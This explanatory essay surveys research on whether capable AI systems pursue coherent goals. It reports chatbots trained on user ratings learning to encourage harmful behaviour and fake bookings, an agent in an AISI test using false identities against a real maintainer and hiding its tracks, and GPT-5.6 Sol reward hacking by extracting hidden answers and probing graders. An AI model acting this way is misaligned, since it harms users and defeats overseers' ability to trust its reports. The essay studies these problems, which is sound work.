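The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) suspected that consistency falls as intelligence rises. He observed that people seem to be the cleverest creatures on the planet, yet they pursue conflicting goals and sabotage themselves. He called his idea the hot mess theory of intelligence, after the slang for someone whose life is in disorder.

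To test it, he had volunteers with a background in neuroscience or machine learning list 60 organisms, well-known people, institutions and machine-learning models. Five volunteers ranked the whole list by intelligence. Six others, who didn't know the hypothesis either, ranked it by coherence, meaning how well a single self-consistent set of goals explains what the entity does. Among living creatures, organisations and models, those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

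These are opinions from a small group of similar people, and Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot. The volunteers largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein also suggests that clever entities may only look incoherent because we understand less of what they do. For example, we understand fewer of a crow's actions than a sea anemone's.

He also asked about two kinds of coherence as if they were one. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong post criticizing his later work, distinguishes having a single simple goal from not undermining yourself. A company with a hundred products has many goals, but its departments needn't work against one another.

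An incoherent system can still be effective. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that the capability an entity applies to a goal is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it uses coherently. To use invented figures, an entity with a capability of 10 that uses 90% of it coherently applies 9, while one with a capability of 100 that uses only 30% applies 30. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* therefore recommends asking how much influence a system has on its surroundings, which seems the better question for anyone worried about harm.

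### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein is one of the authors. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts. Bias is how far its average answer is from the right one, so it captures being wrong in the same direction every time. Variance is how much the answers differ from one another. The two parts add up:

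error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its answers scatter around the right one.

Suppose three systems each predict four times how many milliseconds a change will add to a program's running time. The true figure is 10.

| System | Predictions | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
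| A | 13, 15, 13, 15 | 16 | 1 | 17 | 6% |
| B | 7, 15, 7, 15 | 1 | 16 | 17 | 94% |
| C | 10, 12, 10, 12 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |

System A's predictions average 14, which is 4 too high, and each is 1 away from that average. System B has the same total error, but nearly all of it is scatter. Hägele and colleagues think failures like A's would resemble the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, and failures like B's would resemble industrial accidents.

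Error-incoherence is easy to misread because it can rise while a model becomes more accurate and no less consistent. System C's predictions vary exactly as much as A's, but its error-incoherence is eight times as high because it lacks most of A's bias.

Bias isn't proof of a goal, either. System A may want the change to look slow, or it may not know that the program stores some results for reuse. A system can also vary its behavior while pursuing a single goal. For example, one that seeks approval might send a reviewer measurements one day and flattery the next.

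### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models, all from 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and safety questions, such as whether the model would accept changes to its objectives. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the repairs, they recorded which of the software's automated tests each attempt passed.

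Error-incoherence was higher on questions that the models reasoned about for longer. These questions were also harder, so Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question into a half that took more reasoning and a half that took less. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the half with more reasoning had considerably higher error-incoherence. The same held for software repairs that took more actions.

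This pattern is robust, but its cause is unclear. A short argument may lead to only one or two of the options in a multiple-choice question, while a long one can lead to any of them, so the scatter would come partly from the questions. When Hägele and colleagues *told* models to reason for longer, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

Averaging several answers also helped, because it divides the variance by the number of answers and doesn't change the bias. If system B averaged 16 predictions each time, its variance would fall from 16 to 1, and its total error from 17 to 2. But this works only when a system can try again before any of its answers take effect, so it can't help with messages the system has already sent to a reviewer.

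Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, they were about as incoherent or somewhat more so, though that trend was noisy.

The clearest increase came from an artificial task in which Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks ended up closer to that point, but bias shrank faster than variance as the networks grew. Hägele and colleagues infer that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to follow it steadily.

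*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the smaller networks missed the lowest point because they lacked ability, rather than because they were pursuing a different goal. It also argues that most of the experiments show coherence staying the same or improving with size. A co-author of the "Hot Mess" paper replied that two of its three main comparisons show a strong increase in incoherence. But those two are the 2023 survey and the artificial task, so neither measures how a working language model changes as it grows.

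In the same discussion, a member of the team conceded that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name, and that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply about superintelligence. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* goes further, arguing that the measure lumps together at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

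Hägele and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. Almost none of the ways a complex system could behave amount to pursuing a fixed objective, so developers shouldn't expect to get one that does without considerable effort. The critic answers that almost none amount to writing grammatical English either, yet training produces systems that write it. Companies are making that effort because they want systems that can finish long and difficult projects.

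The reply is that companies train their systems to reduce total error, not to make one kind of error rather than another. That distinction is fair, but it makes the result less reassuring. A share of the remaining errors doesn't measure how often a powerful system will steadily pursue a goal of its own, which is what people who fear such a system want to know.

The reassurance also depends on developers rewarding what they want. Hägele and colleagues believe this was mostly true in these tasks. If a company rewards approval when it wants good code, better training will make the system better at getting approval. Hägele and colleagues worry that this kind of bias would come to dominate as the other errors shrank.

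### Preferences that fit together

A different test suggests that larger models have more coherent values. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders, since a model might favour whichever came first.

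The researchers then looked for circular preferences, such as preferring fast code to tidy code, tidy code to short code, and short code to fast code. If a model chose by tossing a coin, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a circle. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did.

Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether a utility function could account for the choices. They gave each outcome *x* an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², to allow for wavering. The chance that a model prefers *x* to *y* is then:

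Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose fast code has an average utility of 1.04, tidy code 0.52 and short code 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The model will prefer fast to tidy 70% of the time, tidy to short 70%, and fast to short 85%. Such functions predicted the usual choices of larger real models better than those of smaller ones.

Larger models also came closer to the von Neumann–Morgenstern picture in other ways. The value they put on a gamble was closer to the average value of its possible outcomes. They also seemed to value some situations as steps towards others. This pattern disappeared when Mazeika and colleagues made the links between the situations unrealistic.

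Some of the preferences resemble Bostrom's instrumental goals. Larger models were more opposed to futures in which their own preferences had reversed, although Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that current models resist being changed. Larger models also tended to rate coercive power lower, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that AI systems seek control.

All of this concerns what models say they prefer. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a burning museum, and the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. But these answers are still only stated preferences, and a model could state consistent preferences without acting on them.

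These findings are compatible with those of Hägele and colleagues, who measured how much a model's wrong answers varied, while Mazeika and colleagues tested whether its usual choices fit together. The invented model's usual choices fit a utility function perfectly, but if it made each of the three choices once, independently, the results would form a circle about 15% of the time.

The tasks also differed. Choosing A or B is a single decision, while repairing software takes many steps, and a system can go wrong at each one. A larger model could therefore have firmer preferences than a smaller one and still fail unpredictably on long tasks.

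### Using the abilities a model has

Neither test shows how hard a model tries. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured this by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it fully used its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (achievable result − random result)

A score of 1 means the model performs as well as its capabilities allow, and 0 means it does no better than chance. Even a weak model can score 1 if it uses its capabilities fully.

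Finding out what is achievable is hard. Everitt and colleagues used tasks that divide into simpler ones. In one, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of up to five simulated blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements are slightly wrong, so it needs several to judge a block's height accurately. The researchers first gave the model a single block and asked only for its height, which told them how accurately it could measure. They then simulated a builder that made errors of that size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest.

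Blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, so the combined height of two random blocks averages 15 cm. If the simulated builder averaged 17.4 cm with five blocks and the model averaged 16.6 cm (invented figures), the model's goal-directedness would be its 1.6 cm gain over random choice divided by the builder's 2.4 cm gain, or about 0.67.

Harder versions of the task required two towers of equal height. In some, the program also changed the model's actions at random or interrupted it with Wikipedia passages. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most performed below their ability. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring height was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block more than once, but went ahead after measuring each one once.

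Everitt and colleagues found that goal-directedness didn't closely follow ability. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified tower, but no better than other models when they also had to plan it. The models ranked similarly across the four main tasks, which suggests that the researchers were measuring a real trait. They also told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. These prompts raised or lowered its results, but even with encouragement it fell well short of its potential.

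In these eight models, greater ability did not reliably come with greater effort, at least in tasks with toy blocks. The evidence is weaker for current systems. The two most goal-directed models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were among the newest tested, and the study left out models trained to reason at length because they kept making up the program's replies. Some of the shortfall in effort may also reflect other goals, since developers often train models to be brief.

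Full goal-directedness isn't always desirable. If forging results counted as a relevant ability, a system that could forge them but refused would score as less goal-directed. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that many ethical principles depend on this kind of restraint, such as making money without committing fraud.

### What counts as having a goal

Everitt and colleagues knew the goal because they had supplied it. Finding a goal that nobody supplied is harder, and researchers disagree about what counts as having one. On a *behavioural* definition, a system has a goal if the goal explains the system's behaviour. On a *mechanistic* definition, something inside the system must represent the goal or drive the system towards it.

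Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, find problems with both. They discuss a behavioural definition by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, under which a mouse has the goal of reaching some cheese to the extent that this goal predicts its movements. But the same movements may fit several goals. The mouse might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. Similarly, if an AI system improves its code until the reviewer accepts it, its goal might be good code, approval or an end to the conversation.

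A system's goal is also hard to identify from its internals. Two systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means, so a tool that detects the goal in one may miss it in the other. The goal may also lie partly outside the system. For example, a mouse that has learned to look for something yellow may reliably find cheese without representing cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard cite research in which mice appeared to encode their progress through a task instead of its goal.

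They also trained up to 1,000 very simple networks, each on one of two tasks, but a program trained to tell from a network's internal settings which task it had learned did no better than guessing. This is weak evidence about language models, since the networks only sorted points into two groups and had no goal to pursue. Mazeika and colleagues had more success with language models. They could estimate the utility a model would assign to an outcome from its internal activity as it read about that outcome, and the estimates were better for larger models. But a model can contain information about preferences that doesn't drive its behavior.

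Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and recommend watching how systems behave in realistic simulations. They are right that no amount of observation will single out one exact description of a goal, but for most purposes we don't need one. If a system stops testing its code once its reviewer starts approving everything, it probably wasn't pursuing good code, even if we can't tell exactly what its goal was. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with analysis of the model's internal representations, which makes sense because each can check the other.

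### What would settle the matter

To test this, researchers would need a series of systems of increasing ability, and tasks long enough for things to go wrong. They would first measure each system's component skills, as Everitt and colleagues did, so that they could tell whether a system failed because it lacked a skill or because it wasn't pursuing the goal. Then they would repeat each task many times with different obstacles and different reviewers, including some who would approve bad code. If a system kept reaching the same result by different routes, that result would be a good candidate for its goal. If it was the goal, altering the part of the network that seemed to represent it should change the system's choices in all of these situations.

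The figure to report would be the share of all attempts in which a system steadily pursued something nobody had asked for. System C's high error-incoherence would then cause no confusion, because its errors are small and would add little to that share.

The experiment would also have to separate the effects of ability from those of training. Developers could train one series of systems only to predict and reward another for getting results. If both series pursued goals more consistently as they became more capable, it would be difficult to keep a highly intelligent system free of goals. If this happened only in the series rewarded for results, developers could avoid it by training for prediction alone, though they would lose some of the help with long projects that they are trying to sell.

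## Does pursuing a goal lead to manipulation nobody asked for?

A system can learn to manipulate people without anyone wanting it to if its reward depends on how people react and manipulation sometimes raises that reward. Researchers have shown this clearly in simulations. The evidence from real platforms and AI agents is more limited and also fits other explanations.

Suppose a company rewards its system each time a code reviewer approves a change. Training could then go like this:

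1. The system writes many messages to reviewers, which differ partly by chance.
2. A few of them happen to claim, falsely, that other users are waiting for the change.
3. Reviewers approve those changes slightly more often.
4. Training makes whatever came before an approval more likely next time, including the false claim.

Training can make a false claim common even if the claim raises approval only slightly. In an invented example, 10% of messages make the claim, and reviewers approve 60% of the changes that come with it and 50% of the others. If each round of training scales the frequency of each kind of message in proportion to its approval rate, the claim appears in about 12% of messages after one round, half after 12 rounds and 90% after 24.

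Nobody at the company chose this, and the system doesn't need to represent what reviewers believe. It doesn't have to be pursuing a goal when it writes the message, because training may have left it with a habit it repeats whether or not the habit works. A system that does pursue approval could find the trick sooner by working out that reviewers dislike keeping people waiting. Influencing reviewers would then be an instrumental goal.

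In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) describe the underlying problem as telling a system what to achieve but not how. They call an incentive *revealed* if the system would learn the rewarded behaviour given enough ability and training, and *hidden* if it wouldn't.

Developers can reveal a hidden incentive to an AI system by changing how they train it, even if the reward stays the same. Krueger and colleagues showed this with a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more in the current round, but cooperating adds a full point to the next one. An agent trained to care only about the current round should defect, and with a standard training method it nearly always did. The researchers then trained many such agents side by side and repeatedly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the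 best fifth. The agents then often cooperated, because this selection favoured agents whose earlier moves had set up later gains. Cooperation is harmless in this game, but the same change in training could teach a system to change its users in ways that earn it more reward later.

### Recommenders in simulation

Recommender systems choose which videos, posts or products people see. If developers score a recommender on how well it predicts clicks, it can raise its score by predicting better or by making its users more predictable. For example, it could narrow their interests or drive away the people whose tastes are hardest to predict.

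Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender. When they added the same selection among competing copies, the recommender's accuracy improved sooner, and its users' interests drifted faster and further. The extra drift appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that less accurate ones couldn't find the incentive. The simulation assumed that reading about a topic makes people more interested in it, so the experiment shows only that a change in training can increase this kind of drift.

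In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulated a recommender that learned a more elaborate strategy. It offered each user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned a reward for each click. The simulated users had one weakness, loosely based on research into social media: articles from the opposing side made them keener on their own side. With left-wing users, the recommender learned to act in three phases:

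- For roughly the first quarter of the articles, it mostly offered left-wing and centrist ones and learned which the user preferred.
- For the second quarter, it mostly offered right-wing articles, although the user seldom clicked on them.
- For the rest, it mostly offered left-wing articles to a user who had become more left-wing.

It did the reverse with right-wing users. With centrists, whom it couldn't polarise, it simply offered what they liked.

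A rough calculation shows why this gets more clicks. One of the simulated users begins by clicking on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones, so 30 left-wing articles would get 12 clicks on average. Suppose each right-wing article multiplies the user's chance of clicking on a left-wing one by 1.1 (an invented figure), up to the simulation's limit of 75%. Seven right-wing articles followed by 23 left-wing ones would then get about 18 clicks.

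The recommender did all this with six numbers, which recorded how many articles from each source it had offered and how many of those the user had clicked on. It had no explicit model of the user's opinions. The strategy also worked on users it hadn't been trained on.

However, a crude alternative earned similar rewards by recommending the first third of the articles at random, then sticking with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept leading to the polarising strategy even though another strategy with similar rewards was available. The comparison is a little unfair, since random recommendations polarise people too.

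They also propose testing a real recommender by comparing it with one trained the same way in an imagined world where recommendations can't change what people like. If the two would ever recommend different things, the real one is exploiting its influence.

The problem gets worse when a system plans further ahead. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared a simulated recommender that optimized for immediate engagement with one that optimized for long-term engagement. They measured how much users valued the items they chose, and how much the same users would have valued those items under their initial preferences. They also simulated users who received random recommendations, to estimate how people's preferences would have changed without a recommender.

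| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by undisturbed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender did best by the usual measure because its users had come to like what it offered. By the other two measures, its recommendations had negative value. The short-term recommender also shifted people's preferences, but less.

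The last row shows a remedy, which is to reward the recommender for the two other values as well as for engagement. This recommender did well on those measures, as expected, because it was trained on them. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it was about 30%, which a company that depends on advertising might not accept. They also acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that a long-term recommender would act on its incentive, and that not every real setting will work this way.

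### Influence on real platforms

Real platforms reward their systems for how people behave. *Agentic AI* (2026) describes how YouTube switched from counting clicks to counting watch time around 2011 or 2012, and how platforms began to use signals such as how long people linger on a post to infer what they want.

Those signals can differ from what people say they want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users recruited in February 2023: the first ten that the platform's algorithm would have shown them and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the most recent ones (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the other political side (by 0.24), and they left readers feeling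 worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political tweets it chose.

This is good evidence that ranking by engagement can serve people badly, but not that the algorithm was changing people so that they would engage more. At that time, Twitter ranked each tweet by whether the user was likely to react to it, for example by replying or lingering, so its algorithm was closer to the short-term recommender in the simulation.

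A larger experiment did find that a feed can change opinions. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X (formerly Twitter) to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased users' engagement and moved their views on policy and current politics 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, but had no detectable effect on which party they supported.

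Switching the algorithm *off* had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and people kept following those accounts after it was switched off. This may also explain why an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram, which tested only removing the algorithm, found no political effects.

Gauthier and colleagues didn't test whether people became easier to engage because their opinions had moved, which is what would distinguish a recommender that exploits its influence from one that merely has some. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) comes closer to testing this. In this field experiment, a platform's temporary campaign for social good changed how people used the service. The recommender learned from the changed behaviour and adjusted people's feeds, and engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. However, the recommender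 only prolonged a change that a campaign designed by people had started.

The test that Kasirzadeh and Evans propose would probably require a platform's cooperation, because it involves training a second recommender whose reward doesn't increase when it changes its users. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence recommenders have in practice. The two studies of Twitter and X measured what a feed shows people and how it affects them, but they don't show whether a recommender does these things because they increase its reward.

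### Training chatbots on users' ratings

Language models face a similar incentive when developers train them to please people. The 2023 benchmark MACHIAVELLI tested for a conflict between reward and good conduct by having AI agents play text adventure games. Its creators found some tension between the two, but they could also make agents behave better and still play competently. The games' writers decide when ruthlessness is rewarded, so the results are weak evidence of how often it is rewarded elsewhere.

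Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied training itself. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe, and rewarded it for a thumbs-up from simulated users. Other language models, or copies of the same one, played the users. After each batch of conversations, the researchers made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and repeated this until the ratings stopped improving. They tried four settings:

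- A user tells a therapy chatbot about a strong desire to do something harmful, such as abusing drugs, and likes to hear encouragement.
- A user asks for a ticket, but the booking tool fails in a way that the user can't see.
- A user is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time.
- A user asks a political question that reveals strong opinions.

At first the model mostly behaved well, though it gave some bad advice and often agreed with users' politics. Within a few rounds of training it was encouraging the harmful desires, reporting bookings that hadn't happened, leaving out the risks of harmful choices and agreeing with extreme views. These strategies arose through random variation in its replies, much as in the example of the false claim. Larger models from another family, Gemma 2, developed the same problems.

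Not everyone wants a therapist who encourages harmful behaviour, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users, only some of whom were susceptible. The model could see a short description of each user, and those of susceptible users suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else suitable advice. The result held when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

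A company would get little warning of this from the overall ratings. As an invented example, suppose the model has 1,000 users, of whom 20 are susceptible. Honest advice gets a thumbs-up from 80% of ordinary users and 20% of susceptible ones, while encouragement gets one from 10% of ordinary users and 90% of susceptible ones.

| Policy | Thumbs-up from ordinary users | Thumbs-up from susceptible users | Total |
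|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 784 | 4 | 788 |
| Encourages everyone | 98 | 18 | 116 |
| Encourages only the susceptible | 784 | 18 | 802 |

Targeting the susceptible users raises the total by less than 2%, but that policy still has the highest total, so training can produce it. This particular risk is lower with paid raters, because a model usually knows nothing about the individual who will rate it and so can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

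Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. This reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, even when they made up 75% of the data. But it improved the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so a company relying on those tests might think it had solved the problem.

The other remedy was to have a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from lying about tickets but left the incentive in place, and the model learned instead to talk people out of travelling, for instance by raising doubts about the weather.

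The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. It almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often it expressed open willingness to manipulate users for their own good. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its answer, so this apparent intent may not be real. Williams and colleagues call the pattern "RL-induced motivated reasoning" because training with rewards had changed the model's behaviour and the justifications had followed.

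These users were simulated, and the researchers decided what would please them. In the setting where users were unsure about trying something harmful, the simulation gave those who went ahead a good experience, which the researchers admit is unrealistic. Still, the 2% result means their conclusion doesn't depend on most people responding this way. They also cite a study with real people by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human ratings made models better at convincing raters that wrong answers were right.

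### An AI agent and a real maintainer

AISI gave seven models a security challenge to solve, in a test that wasn't about manipulation. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent used false identities to try to get a real software maintainer to accept code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity.

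This looks like goal pursuit, and AISI concludes that the deception emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task. That is plausible, but the task was unusual. People who break into computer systems often do it by tricking the staff, so an agent solving a security challenge may treat trickery as a normal method. AISI also hadn't told the agents to avoid such tricks. The same behaviour from an agent whose only job was to speed up a program would be much stronger evidence that pursuing any goal can lead to manipulation.

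Some of the instructions also contained a mistake, which led agents to believe they couldn't succeed without going beyond the intended task. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks may push models towards breaking rules. This can't be the whole explanation, because agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

An agent might also have thought it was playing a part in a fictional exercise. AISI says its evidence on this is mixed so far. This matters for judging the agent's intent, since deceiving a character in a story isn't the same as deceiving a person, but the maintainer received real messages either way. If an agent can't reliably tell an exercise from real life, it may treat real people as characters.

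Switching off the developers' misuse filters didn't give the agents a reason to deceive anyone, so the incident is some evidence about the models themselves. But the filters might have stopped the agents early on, so the test is a poor guide to what the public would see.

A rate is also hard to estimate from this incident. Of the 19 unauthorised actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This implies unauthorised actions in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) and 1 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3%). But these runs weren't independent, because one agent left behind messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and some targeted other AI systems instead of people.

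Published incidents may make such behaviour look more common than it is, because an institute that finds nothing odd in its tests has little reason to publish an incident report. But manipulation that succeeds quietly may never come to light, and AISI found this case only because its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic. AISI then reviewed all 122 runs, so readers know how many went as intended. There is no such figure for the case Scott Shambaugh described, in which an AI system attacked him in a blog post. AISI is now checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour, which should show whether the July incident was a fluke.

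### Goal pursuit or copying?

Imitation of human writing might also explain the agent's scheme, because the model could have learned the method by reading about a well-known case. In 2024, a programmer discovered malicious code in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool. Accounts that appear to have been fake had earlier pressed the tool's maintainer to share control of the project.

The simulated recommenders weren't trained on human writing, so they can't have copied manipulation from people. They show that reward alone can produce a strategy of changing people to make them more profitable. Language models learn from both human writing and reward. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the same model behaved much worse after training on ratings than before, so that training clearly caused the change. But the model had already learned from human writing how to flatter and make excuses,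 so the ratings may have taught it when to use those methods rather than the methods themselves.

To separate the two influences, researchers could start with one model trained on human writing and compare three versions of it:

- The *reader* gets no further training.
- The *persuader* learns to get code approved by reviewers who read its messages and can be swayed by them.
- The *engineer* learns to get the same code approved by reviewers who never see its messages, so that only the code matters.

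This adapts Kasirzadeh and Evans's test, since the engineer learns in a world where influencing people gains it nothing. All three versions would then work with new reviewers who do read messages. If all three manipulated these reviewers equally often, copying would be the best explanation. If only the persuader manipulated them more than the reader did, the incentive to influence people would be the cause, and companies could reduce the problem by choosing rewards that don't depend on anyone's opinion. The most troubling result would be for the engineer to become more manipulative too, because that would mean training a system to pursue goals can lead it to manipulate people even when manipulation has never helped it.

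Some of the new reviewers should check every claim, so that tricks fail with them. As in the test for intent, what a system does after a trick fails helps to show whether it is pursuing approval or repeating a pattern. The instructions should not encourage ruthlessness, and they should leave the system an honest way to succeed. The researchers should publish every run, including the uneventful ones.

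## Do cheating and manipulation count as ability in tests and safety rules?

Anyone who tests an AI system has to decide whether to count cheating as success, and the decision can make the system look ordinary or far ahead of its rivals. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It found that the model could handle software tasks that take a skilled person about 11 hours if cheating didn't count as success, and more than 270 hours if it did.

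### Three measurements of one model

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Its researchers estimate it by giving the model tasks of different lengths. Length means the time a skilled person would need, and the model may finish much sooner. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) warns against confusing the horizon with how long the model can keep running.

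METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its interim submissions to get information about the hidden tests used to grade its work.

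This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure of a task without doing what the task was meant to achieve. A company that judges its system by the number of changes reviewers approve has the same problem if the system forges test results. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
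| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement of what the model can do. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

An invented example shows how the same runs can produce such different results. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of each length:

| Length of task | Honest successes | Cheats | Failures |
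|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 hours | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 100 hours | 1 | 6 | 3 |

If cheats count as failures, the model succeeds at half of the 10-hour tasks, so its horizon is 10 hours. If we leave the cheats out, it succeeds at five out of eight 10-hour tasks and one out of four 100-hour tasks. Its horizon is then somewhere around 20 hours, but we have only four attempts at the longest tasks. If cheats count as successes, it succeeds at 70% of both the 10-hour and the 100-hour tasks. Its success rate doesn't fall to half even on the longest tasks in the test, so any figure for its horizon is a guess about how it would do on longer ones.

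The choice of how to score cheating also affects how models rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Counting its cheats as successes would put it far ahead of both, but that comparison would be fair only if their cheats counted too.

METR concluded that the model wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research. This is plausible, but METR based it on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress, not on its own measurement. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

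### What each number is good for

The 11.3-hour figure is the most relevant one for a company that wants working software. If a program passes only because the model found out how METR would mark it, the program may fail when a customer uses it. But the figure may be too low, because a model that cheats at a task might have been able to do it honestly. METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat, so clearer instructions might raise the figure.

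Someone worried about danger can't dismiss the cheating as failure, because finding and exploiting a flaw in the test software takes some of the same skills as breaking into other people's computers. Legg and Hutter's formula would also count the cheating, since it includes all reward, however the agent earns it.

But the 270-hour figure depends on how long the *honest* work would take a person, so it doesn't measure skill at cheating either. That person might find the answer in a badly protected file in ten minutes. To measure that skill, testers would have to time people looking for the same flaws.

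A third person might want to know whether the model understands the problems well enough to solve them. For this purpose, it seems reasonable to leave out the runs with cheating, as a teacher might ignore copied answers. But a model may cheat mainly when it is stuck, in which case the remaining runs would be the easier ones and an estimate based on them would be too high. METR also lost all its data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. If there is time, it would be better to fix the flaw and run the task again.

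All three figures depend on METR noticing the cheating, because any cheat it misses counts as an honest success. METR is somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, since this suggests that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. METR says it could become more concerned if future models showed much less misbehavior, because they might have learned to hide it.

A low rate of detected cheating could mean that a model rarely cheats or that it cheats without being caught. Testers could partly tell which by planting flaws in the test and secretly recording whether the model uses them. However, a model that suspected a trap might behave well only during the test.

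### A test in which misleading the judge is the task

METR treats trickery as failure, but a machine can't pass the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950 without it. A judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, both trying to seem human, and has to pick out the person. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) summarises Turing's reasoning that if people can't tell the two apart, they have no grounds for calling only the person intelligent. Turing thought the test would cover a very broad range of abilities because the judge may raise almost any subject.

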